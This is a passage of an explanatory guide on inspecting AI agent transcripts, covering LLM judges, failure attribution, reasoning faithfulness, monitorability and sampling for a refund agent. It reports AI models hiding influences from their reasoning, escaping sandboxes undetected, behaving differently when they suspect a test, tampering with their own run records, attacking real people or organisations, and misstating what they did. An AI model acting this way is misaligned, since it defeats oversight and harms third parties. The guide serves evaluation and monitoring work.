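People must also agree with one another. A common measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

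Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random while keeping their own proportion of yes and no answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Im's study, two annotators met to clarify the criterion, then agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 74.2% of runs. But both answered yes most of the time, so they would have agreed on about 63% by chance, and kappa was only 0.31. None of the graders did better on this question than a rule that always answers "compliant", but with labels this uncertain, it is hard to know how much of that failure is due to the graders.

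Judges can do very well on easier questions. After their keyword search failed, Dubois and colleagues built a judge that sorted runs into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On 400 runs that a researcher had labelled, the judge's category matched the researcher's label 99.0% of the time. That figure probably somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because refusals are often explicit and, with only one person labelling, there was no way to see where people would disagree. The researchers then widened one definition to include agents that give up and claim the task is unsolvable, and retested the judge on the same validation set. A fresh set would have been better, because improvements made after studying one set of runs may not carry over to others. High accuracy on refusals is also weak evidence of how well the same judge would detect a misquoted policy.

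The guide has practical advice for improving a judge.

- Define every category and give examples that do and don't belong in it.
- Ask for an explanation before the verdict, and for the passage that supports it. Judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.
- Split long transcripts into pieces, unless the question is about the whole conversation.
- State clearly that the job is to grade the transcript. Judges sometimes start doing the task themselves.
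- Validate the judge again whenever its model changes.

Developers can compare judges using public collections of human labels. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains more than 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents, which experts labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. It tested 12 LLM judges and found that a judge given a simpler version of the transcript could agree more closely with the experts than earlier, more elaborate approaches did. The web benchmarks' coded checks rejected many runs that the experts accepted, whereas the judges in Im's customer-service tasks were too lenient, so a tester can't assume which way a grader will err.

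*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to phone apps and also asks annotators whether the task was achievable. *AJ-Bench* (2026) extends it to judges that can use tools and inspect the environment. Such a judge could check the refunds table instead of relying on the transcript.

### Reading by people

Human reading is the most expensive method, but a little of it has to come first, because people can't write a rule or a rubric for behaviour they haven't noticed. It can't cover everything, however. When CAISI searched its evaluations for cheating, it found that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, so it built a system of LLM reviewers to help.

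Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. To understand a particular incident, reading the five turns before and after it is often more helpful than reading the whole run. They also recommend including both passes and failures, runs of different lengths, and more than a proportional share of rare but important cases. For the shop, that means reading many of the conversations with impostors, even if they are a small share of the total.

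Tasks that an agent passes only some of the time are especially instructive. If it passed the kettle task four times and failed once, the reader can compare the failed trajectory with a successful one and look for where they diverge.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) applies the same idea to two models. When Transluce ran the benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce compared one model's failures with the other's successes and found a possible cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. It tended to start long jobs, such as training runs, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This doesn't prove that the newer model is better, because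 the tasks excluded for its slowness may also be ones that were hard for it. But the finding gives the developers a specific change to try, such as stating the time limit in the instructions.

### Finding the error that mattered

A failed run may contain several mistakes, some of which the agent corrected. To fix the agent, a developer wants to find the *decisive error*, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

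In one example, several agents work together to count the films that two top-ten lists have in common. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table that correctly puts *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent overlooks that entry when it compares the lists. This is the decisive error, although the system doesn't give its wrong answer, five instead of six, until step 19.

Researchers use Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 human-annotated failed runs, to test whether models can find such errors. *Step accuracy* is how often a method names the right step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the right agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

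A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the need to work out the causes of failures afterwards. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause.

Deng and colleagues tested eight methods on both benchmarks, using GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The simplest method gives the model the whole transcript and asks for the decisive error. DeFA, their own method, first maps which earlier steps each step drew information from. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive error from among them. The ranges below cover the three models.

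| Benchmark and measure | Asking directly | DeFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, exact step | 15–18% | 49–53% |
| Who&When, within three steps | 61–73% | 69–72% |
| Who&When Pro, exact step | 68–72% | 76–80% |
| Who&When Pro, within three steps | 89–92% | 93–95% |

On the original benchmark, the best method finds the exact step only about half the time. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026), which also traces dependencies between steps, reports 46.0% on runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% on the harder runs from hand-built ones. But the gap between asking directly and using DeFA nearly disappears if an answer within three steps is good enough. If the run is long, a simple prompt may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. In a ten-step run, three steps on either side can cover most of the transcript.

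The same models were tested on both benchmarks, so the higher scores on Who&When Pro don't mean that models have become better at locating errors. Inserted errors may stand out more than those an agent makes naturally. The labels also differ in quality. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that choosing the decisive step by hand is often ambiguous, so some answers marked wrong on the original benchmark may be defensible. The methods were much worse at naming the type of error than at locating it. DeFA scored 34% to 41% on naming the type in Who&When Pro.

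A developer can check a diagnosis by experiment. If the refund agent seems to have failed because it misread the price in `get_order`'s reply, the developer can restore the run to that point, correct the reading and let the agent continue. The developer should do this several times, then let the agent continue from just before the misreading the same number of times without the correction. If the corrected runs pass much more often, the diagnosis is probably right.

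Imperfect automated diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's findings into a system that writes lessons for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual analysis. But these diagnoses don't help with corrupt successes, because only a failed run has a decisive error.

### Runs too long to read

The kettle transcript fits on a page or two, but the AI Security Institute now has to analyze runs that fill hundreds of pages. It records evaluations with Inspect, its open-source testing framework, and searches the transcripts with Inspect Scout, a companion tool that can apply coded rules and LLM judges to large collections of them. In October 2026 the institute released Transect, which turns one long run into a timeline.

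Transect numbers each output of the main agent and arranges everything else in layers along that scale. Some layers contain recorded facts, such as token use, messages from the human operator and when the agent handed work to helpers. Others contain a judge's labels for what the agent was doing. A reader can click any label or event to see the passage it came from.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine learning paper. The agent and its 79 helpers produced almost 13 million tokens. Drafting and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while coming up with solutions used only about 22,000. Automated checks couldn't confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in a human paper on the same problem. A reviewer could have checked the references using only the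 finished paper, but would have needed the trajectory to see how the agents divided their effort.

The judge for the activity labels was also Claude Opus 4.7. It labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for 81.7% of them. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this shows only that the judge is consistent, and that showing the labels are correct would require independent labels from people. Im's judge was even more consistent.

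The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the judge may have missed some that came up during other work, because it could give each output only one main label. To find out, someone who knows the field would have to read the transcript at the points where a researcher would expect a new idea.

Testers can also ask a coding agent to do the whole analysis. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may misread the data or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that the final output won't show these errors. To address this, Transluce has the agent set out its analysis as a series of steps that a person can inspect. A simpler precaution would help the refund shop a lot. Next to every count of violations, testers can list the runs and the exact messages behind it, so that a colleague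 can open five of them and check.

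## What a transcript cannot show

A colleague who opens five of the runs behind a count can check whether the tester read the transcripts correctly, but not whether the transcripts are accurate. Some parts of a transcript are much more reliable than others because different programs write them. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log by whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produced each part. The table similarly divides the evidence about the kettle refund, starting with the most reliable.

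| Evidence | Written by | What a tester can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new row in the refunds table | Payment system | The shop issued a $60 refund | What the agent did beforehand |
| The call to `verify_customer` and its reply | Harness | The agent asked for the check and received a match | Whether the agent took any notice of the reply |
| "I've confirmed your details" | Model | The agent told the customer this | Whether it is true |
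| "Nine days is inside the limit" | Model | The model wrote this before the refund | Whether it affected the decision |

If the agent writes "I've confirmed your details" but the harness recorded no call to `verify_customer`, the tester should rely on the harness's record. The messages are still the best evidence of what the customer was told, so they are enough to fail an agent that misquoted the policy.

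The harness stores whatever reply it receives, and that reply can be false if the agent can alter the machine that sent it. The shop's identity check runs on a server the agent can't change. But a coding agent often controls the machine it works on, so a tester should rerun the project's tests on a clean copy instead of trusting the results in the transcript.

### Reasons written after the decision

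Suppose the refund agent turns down a rude customer, and its visible reasoning mentions only that her photo doesn't show the leak. The transcript can't show whether her rudeness affected the decision or even determined it, because a model does a lot of computation for every word it writes, and none of it appears in the transcript. The model can choose an action first and then write a plausible justification.

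*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) uses a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025 between two kinds of chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. In *rationalisation*, the model already has its answer, so its written reasoning need not include the true reason. In *computation*, the model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, so a reader can see them.

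Researchers have found that models rationalise when answering ordinary questions as well as in artificial tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

The shop can't settle the case of the rude customer by reading the transcript more closely. It can run the task several times with a rude customer and several times with a polite one, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the refusals stop when the customer is polite.

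### The planted hint

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it mentions what influenced the answer. The usual test for this also changes one thing and watches the result. Young (2026) ran it on 498 multiple-choice questions in *Lie to Me*.

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
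3. The hint counts as having influenced the model if the answer changed, and changed to the one in the hint.
4. For those cases only, a judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

In the best-known version of this experiment, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an overall rate of 69.7%.

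DeepSeek-R1 was among the 12 and scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

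Step 3 also has a weakness, because models sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance and then have no influence to acknowledge. One hint was a false claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. Models acknowledged this hint only 35.5% of the time, but it appeared to change just 650 answers in nearly 6,000 runs. If models would have switched to the hinted answer anyway in 3% of runs, chance would account for more than a quarter of those changes.

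Dhoot and colleagues allow for this in a newer experiment, published in October 2026, with eleven models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They count how often a model chooses the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtract how often it chooses that answer when there is no hint. With a simple hint, a tag beside the question that stated the wrong answer, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points across the eleven models. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference.

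Other hints had to be calculated. One gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and points to option C. With hints like this, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but nearly always showed the calculation. This is good news for testers, because an elaborate plan to break a rule should be harder to hide than a simple bias. However, the models may have ignored some hints because working them out made the trick obvious, and the experiment can't distinguish that from an inability to follow them without writing out the calculation.

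Leaked answers give testers more reason for concern. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model often solved the puzzle without needing the hint. But if an agent opens a file containing the right answer and then gives that answer, the lack of any mention in its reasoning is poor evidence that it didn't copy.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

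Models differ in how much work they can do without writing down their steps. Writing out the multiplication of large numbers raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, so unlike most of the other models, it could do most of these calculations silently.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

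*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

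Its researchers also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, the monitor sometimes failed to recognise what an agent was doing, even with a complete and accurate record of its actions.

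The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two of the same abilities. Better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

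### When the provider shows only a summary

Some evaluators never see the reasoning itself, because the provider gives them a summary or nothing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some idea of what they miss. It uses keywords to look for mentions of a planted hint in 10,506 cases where the hint changed a model's answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
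| In both the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the visible answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the visible answers would find the hint in about a third of cases, while a reader who also saw the reasoning would find it in 88%. The loss from a summary should be smaller than these figures suggest, because a keyword match doesn't prove that the model admitted relying on the hint, and a good summary would preserve some of what the answers leave out.

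If a summary of the refund agent's reasoning doesn't mention the customer's rudeness, the evaluator also can't tell whether the model didn't write about it or the summariser left it out. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.5's result on simple hints, because Dhoot and colleagues don't say whether they had full reasoning or summaries from the closed models. An evaluator who has only summaries should say so beside the verdict, and shouldn't report that the agent never considered breaking a rule.

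Providers can share full reasoning with evaluators without publishing it. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

### Agents that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for a model behaving the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Awareness does little harm to a test if the model is invariant, but invariance is difficult to establish.

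In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor, so an agent's suspicion that it is being watched can change its transcript as well as its behaviour.

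A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

The effect on a verdict could be large. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 10% of real conversations but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of trials. The shop's 200 trials would contain about 2 skipped checks instead of 20, so the tester would badly underestimate the problem even though each transcript was accurate.

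Outcome checks have the same weakness. An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test also leaves the database in a better state, and a grader that reads only the refunds table can't correct for that. The grader would have to read the agent's reasoning to find signs of suspicion, which appear there only sometimes. Using only the stored tool calls, the shop can compare how often the agent checks identity in tests and in live conversations.

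Bad behaviour is much harder to explain away. During a security test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

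XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have known they were being evaluated. A clean run from a model that suspects a test is consistent with both explanations.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

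Agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. To prevent this, the harness should send each step as it happens to separate storage, where the agent's account cannot change or delete it. The graders and their results should be protected in the same way. A refund agent has far fewer opportunities to tamper than an agent with the use of a whole computer, but these precautions take little work.

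The outcome check can also test the transcript. Successful calls to `issue_refund` should match new rows in the refunds table one to one. If a row has no matching call, the software may have failed to store a step, or the agent may have added the row another way. If a call has no matching row, the reply in the transcript may be false. In either case, someone should investigate before accepting any verdict on the run. Steps that change nothing, such as opening an order, leave no row, so the tester has to compare them with the order system's own log.

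### The case for reading imperfect transcripts

These limits could be a reason not to inspect transcripts at all. Transcripts may be incomplete or misleading, and the LLM judges that read them also make mistakes, so inspection may simply replace one evaluation problem with another. A tester with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on more tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that an imperfect log still contains information that outcomes lack. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considers it. They also argue that a model too unreliable to do a long task can still review the transcript competently, because looking for one behaviour in a finished text is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Despite its warnings, the AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly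 when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

The reply is convincing as long as testers treat finding a problem in a transcript as stronger evidence than finding none. If the refund agent writes that it will skip the identity check to save time, and the tool calls show that it did, the tester has learned something that no database query could reveal. The tester learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, and even less when the model is newer.

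Most of the doubt is about why an agent acted, and the shop's most serious rule doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. A run fails if the harness recorded a call to `get_order` before `verify_customer` returned a match, whatever reasons the model wrote down.

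## Deciding how much inspection a release needs

A program can check that rule on all 200 runs in seconds, but people are much slower. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced annotators took about 20 minutes to review each customer-service transcript in which an LLM judge had flagged errors. At that speed, reading the shop's 184 passes would take about 61 hours. The shop has to choose which runs to read, and should choose before it sees the pass rate, because a team that has just scored 92% has little motivation to look for faults.

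### Four levels of inspection

Each level in this table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What the tester adds | Suitable tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | A grader checks every outcome | The result shows every duty, and mistakes are cheap to put right | Telling a customer when the shop closes |
| Coded rules | Programs check the tool calls in every run | Some duties show only in the tool calls | Telling a customer where her parcel is, after an identity check |
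| Judge and sample | An LLM judge screens every passing run; people read the flagged runs and a random sample of the others | Some duties depend on what the agent and the customer said | Refunding the kettle |
| Full review | People read every run that touches a high-risk action | The agent can do something that is hard to undo or harms outsiders | Refunding more than $500, or changing the card on an account |

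Each kind of task or action has its own level of inspection, so one agent can need all four levels. The level also depends on the stakes. A wrong parcel status is a nuisance at a kettle shop, but at a pharmacy it could make a patient miss a dose.

For full review, the shop uses code to find the runs in which the agent requested a large refund or a change of card. People read every one of these runs, even if the rules and the judge found nothing. In live use, it is better for a person to approve these actions before they happen. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams that work this way. At one, the agent recommends a repair to a computer system and an engineer carries it out.

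How much to inspect also depends on the stage of development. After each small change, the shop can grade the results and run the coded rules, since both cost almost nothing. Before a release, it should inspect every task at its full level. Even tasks at the lowest level need some reading at first, because Anthropic doesn't take any score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts.

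Many teams reverse these priorities. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents had people check the agent's work and 52% used LLM judges, but only 42% used coded rules, the cheapest method. The paper attributes this to agents taking on work that needs expert judgement, which is a good reason to add human review but not to leave out coded rules.

### How many transcripts to read

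If a share p of the runs contains a violation, the chance that a random sample of n runs includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of runs with a violation | Chance that reading 50 finds one | Runs to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

So if 2% of runs contain a violation, a team that reads 50 runs has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. The formula assumes a large supply of runs. Among the shop's 184 passes, 2% is about four runs, and a team that reads 97 passes has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those four.

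Finding a violation is easier than measuring how common violations are. One violation in 50 transcripts is consistent with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 11%.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking at runs that barely passed or came close to a limit. This probably finds more faults per hour than random reading, but it can't show how common they are, so the shop should keep the two sets of results separate. Runs of the same task tend to fail together, so the reader should open one random run of each of the 40 tasks before opening a second run of any.

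### What a judge adds

Suppose about 9 of the 184 passing runs (5%) contain violations. A judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs will flag about 7 of those 9 and about 9 of the 175 clean runs. People then have about 16 transcripts to read instead of 184, and fewer than half of the flags are correct.

CAISI found it useful to start with judges that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but never see the violations a judge misses. A judge that caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of clean runs would flag about 44 of the shop's passes. Reading the 28 extra transcripts would take about nine hours and turn up one or two more violations. The extra reading is worth doing when a single violation would do serious harm, and while the shop is still working out what to look for.

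The people who read the flagged runs should write down their own reasons, because a judge can be right that a run contains an error but wrong about what the error is. This happened in roughly a quarter of the flags from the strongest judge that Pisupati and colleagues tested. About 88% of its flags pointed to a real error, but only about 65% gave a sound explanation. The annotators read only transcripts with flags, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

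A judge is less helpful for measuring a rate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. They calculated how many answers people would have to check to measure each model's accuracy, either directly or by estimating the judge's error rates and correcting for them. The judge saved human work in only 6 of the 56 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as much human checking as using no judge. The 84% again meant little, because most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct. These were short answers with a known key, and the saving may be different for long transcripts. Still, the shop should rely on the judge to find violations and on random reading to count the ones it misses.

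### The refund agent's release

The shop decided in advance to release the agent if at least 90% of runs pass. A run that breaks a serious rule doesn't count as a pass. Judged by results alone, 92% of runs pass, which is above the threshold.

The coded rules find no late identity checks and no forbidden refunds among the 184 passes. The judge from the calculation above flags 16 of those passes, which are separate from the 16 runs that failed. Two people read the flagged transcripts and confirm 7 violations. In five, the agent told the customer something false about the refund policy. In the other two, it issued the refund before the customer agreed to the amount. That leaves 177 proper passes in 200 runs, or 88.5%.

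The shop should count those 7 runs as failures, not discard them. CAISI says that evaluators may discard runs in which an agent cheated, if there are only a few. That makes sense when the aim is to measure ability, since a copied answer is little evidence of ability. But if the shop discarded its 7 runs, the score would be 177 out of 193, or 91.7%, and would barely reflect the violations.

The judge has probably missed some violations among the 168 passes it didn't flag. The shop has people check a random third of these, 56 passes, and they find one more violation, another false statement about the policy. The best estimate is therefore that the judge missed three, so about 10 passes contain violations and about 174 runs, or 87%, were done properly. This estimate is uncertain because the check found only one violation. The judge could have missed anywhere from 1 to 13, so the share of runs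 done properly could be anywhere from 82% to 88%.

The shop can check this estimate against the judge's known error rates. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within set limits, combines coded rules and a judge in one formula:

R = m + (1 − m) × (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here R is the estimated share of runs with a violation, m is the share in which code found one, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flags. Se is the share of violations that the judge catches, and Sp is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. For the shop, m is 0, q is 16/184, Se is 0.80 and Sp is 0.95, so R is 4.9%, or about 9 violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the judge's raw rate is biased without such a correction. Here the raw rate would give 16 violations.

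The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of clean runs instead of 5%, the corrected estimate from the same 16 flags is about 14 violations. At 7%, the estimate falls to about 4, which can't be right because people have already confirmed 7. The random sample doesn't depend on those rates, so it is the better basis for a decision.

The judge's flags made the reading more productive. People read 72 transcripts and found 8 violations, whereas 72 chosen at random from all 184 would be expected to contain about 4. Choi and colleagues show that sorting like this doesn't have to be accurate. They grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, which was often badly wrong. They could still estimate accuracy without bias by checking a random sample from each group and weighting the results by group size.

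The 92% would have supported a release, but 88.5% falls short of the shop's condition, as does every value in the estimated range. The 7 violations are known faults in runs that the grader had passed. They count against the release even though 88.5% lies well within the margin of error around 92%, because that margin allows for luck in the choice of tasks and runs, not for faults the grader missed.

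The shop therefore postpones the release. It could make two repairs to address the violations. The payment service can refuse a refund until the customer has confirmed the amount, and the agent's instructions can require it to look up the policy before saying anything about it. The shop then has to run all 200 trials again and inspect them at the same level, because a repair can break something else. If the condition had been 85%, the shop could have released the agent on either figure, though 87% would have passed by a much smaller margin. The shop would still have learned that, if live requests resemble the tests, about 500 in every 10,000 conversations would end with the right refund and a broken rule.

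Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe a similar decision about a travel-planning agent. A coding agent proposed in advance that the developer should act if the planner ignored a customer's change of plan in more than 20% of cases. The planner did so in 21% of cases, and in 5% after the developer added three sentences to its instructions. In three of the four failures before the repair, the planner had stored the new details correctly but repeated the old ones to the customer, so a check of the stored data alone would have missed them. With so few failures, some of the improvement may be chance.

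### What it costs

The cost of running the tests depends on the model and the harness. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that putting one agent through tau-bench's 50 airline tasks costs between $0.31 and $180. At those prices, the shop's 200 runs would cost between about $1 and $720.

If the judge reads 10,000 tokens per run and writes 500, each run costs about 2 cents to judge with GPT-5 and 19 cents with Claude Opus 4.1, at the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used. For human readers, the table assumes 20 minutes per transcript at $20 an hour. *MAADBench* (2026) assumes the same hourly rate, which is low for an expert.

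| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 test runs | | $1 to $720 |
| Coded rules on every run | | Almost nothing |
| Judge on 184 passes | | $3 to $35 |
| People read 16 flagged runs | 5 hours | $107 |
| People read 56 unflagged runs | 19 hours | $373 |
| People read all 184 passes instead | 61 hours | $1,227 |

The reading times are probably too low for the unflagged runs, because nobody has told the reviewer where to look. More careful labelling also costs more. *MAADBench* estimates $38 per run for a dataset in which one person labelled each run and four others verified the labels.

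$1,227 is a small cost for the first release of an agent that will handle money, so reading everything would be reasonable. If the shop releases a new version every week, that reading becomes the work of one and a half full-time employees, and using the judge and the sample starts to save more than it costs.

Judging an agent's run can cost about twice as much as the run itself. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, one attempt at a paper costs about $400. Hugging Face puts the judging at $66 per paper with one model and about $830 with another.

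The shop can also save money by reading a few transcripts before paying for the full test. Doing this might have spared Kapoor and colleagues the runs they had to discard.

### When to inspect more again

An inspection covers the agent as it was that day. The following changes should send a task back to a higher level.

| Change | Why the earlier inspection no longer covers it |
|---|---|
| A new model | It may take shortcuts or break rules that the old one didn't |
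| A new tool | The agent can now do things that no coded rule mentions |
| A new permission, such as a higher refund limit | The same mistake does more harm |
| An unexplained jump in the pass rate | The cause may be a leak or a faulty grader |
| A new model for the judge | Nobody knows its error rates |
| A serious violation in live use | The last inspection missed it |

The shop might raise the inspection level of every task by one for the first release with a new model, but for a new permission it needs to raise only the tasks that use that permission. A task can move down again after people have read 149 random runs of the current version without finding a violation, which makes a violation rate of 2% or more unlikely. Actions that need full review because of the harm they can do should keep getting it even if reviewers find no violations.

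### Violations too rare for a sample

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed them.

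Six runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500. Reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have given a 4% chance of finding one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. When harm is this rare and this serious, the tester has to screen every run. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, so the delay came from not having looked sooner. It also says closer review of network logs could have helped. A coded rule that raises an alarm when a sealed test machine contacts the internet would cost less to run than any judge.

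Anthropic decided to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has deployed a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries aggressively to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a slower system at OpenAI, where a model reviews the tool calls and reasoning of internal coding agents after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a review can reveal a bad habit, but it happens too late to stop actions taken during the session, such as sending a payment.

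### After launch

Once the agent serves real customers, the shop has to rely on evidence other than a pass rate, because nobody has written down the right outcome for each new request.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rules on every conversation | Late identity checks, double refunds | False statements about the policy |
| Random reading each week | Roughly how common violations are | Rare violations |
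| Reports from customers | Problems that nobody had thought of | Faults they can't see, or that benefit them |
| Later corrections, such as reversed refunds and disputed payments | Refunds that turned out to be wrong | Errors that nobody ever corrected |

The coded rules carry over unchanged because "verify before opening an order" applies to every request. Anthropic suggests reviewing user feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week. Reading fifty random conversations would take the shop about 17 hours a week. Three weeks without a violation would cover the 149 transcripts needed to make a violation rate of 2% or more unlikely.

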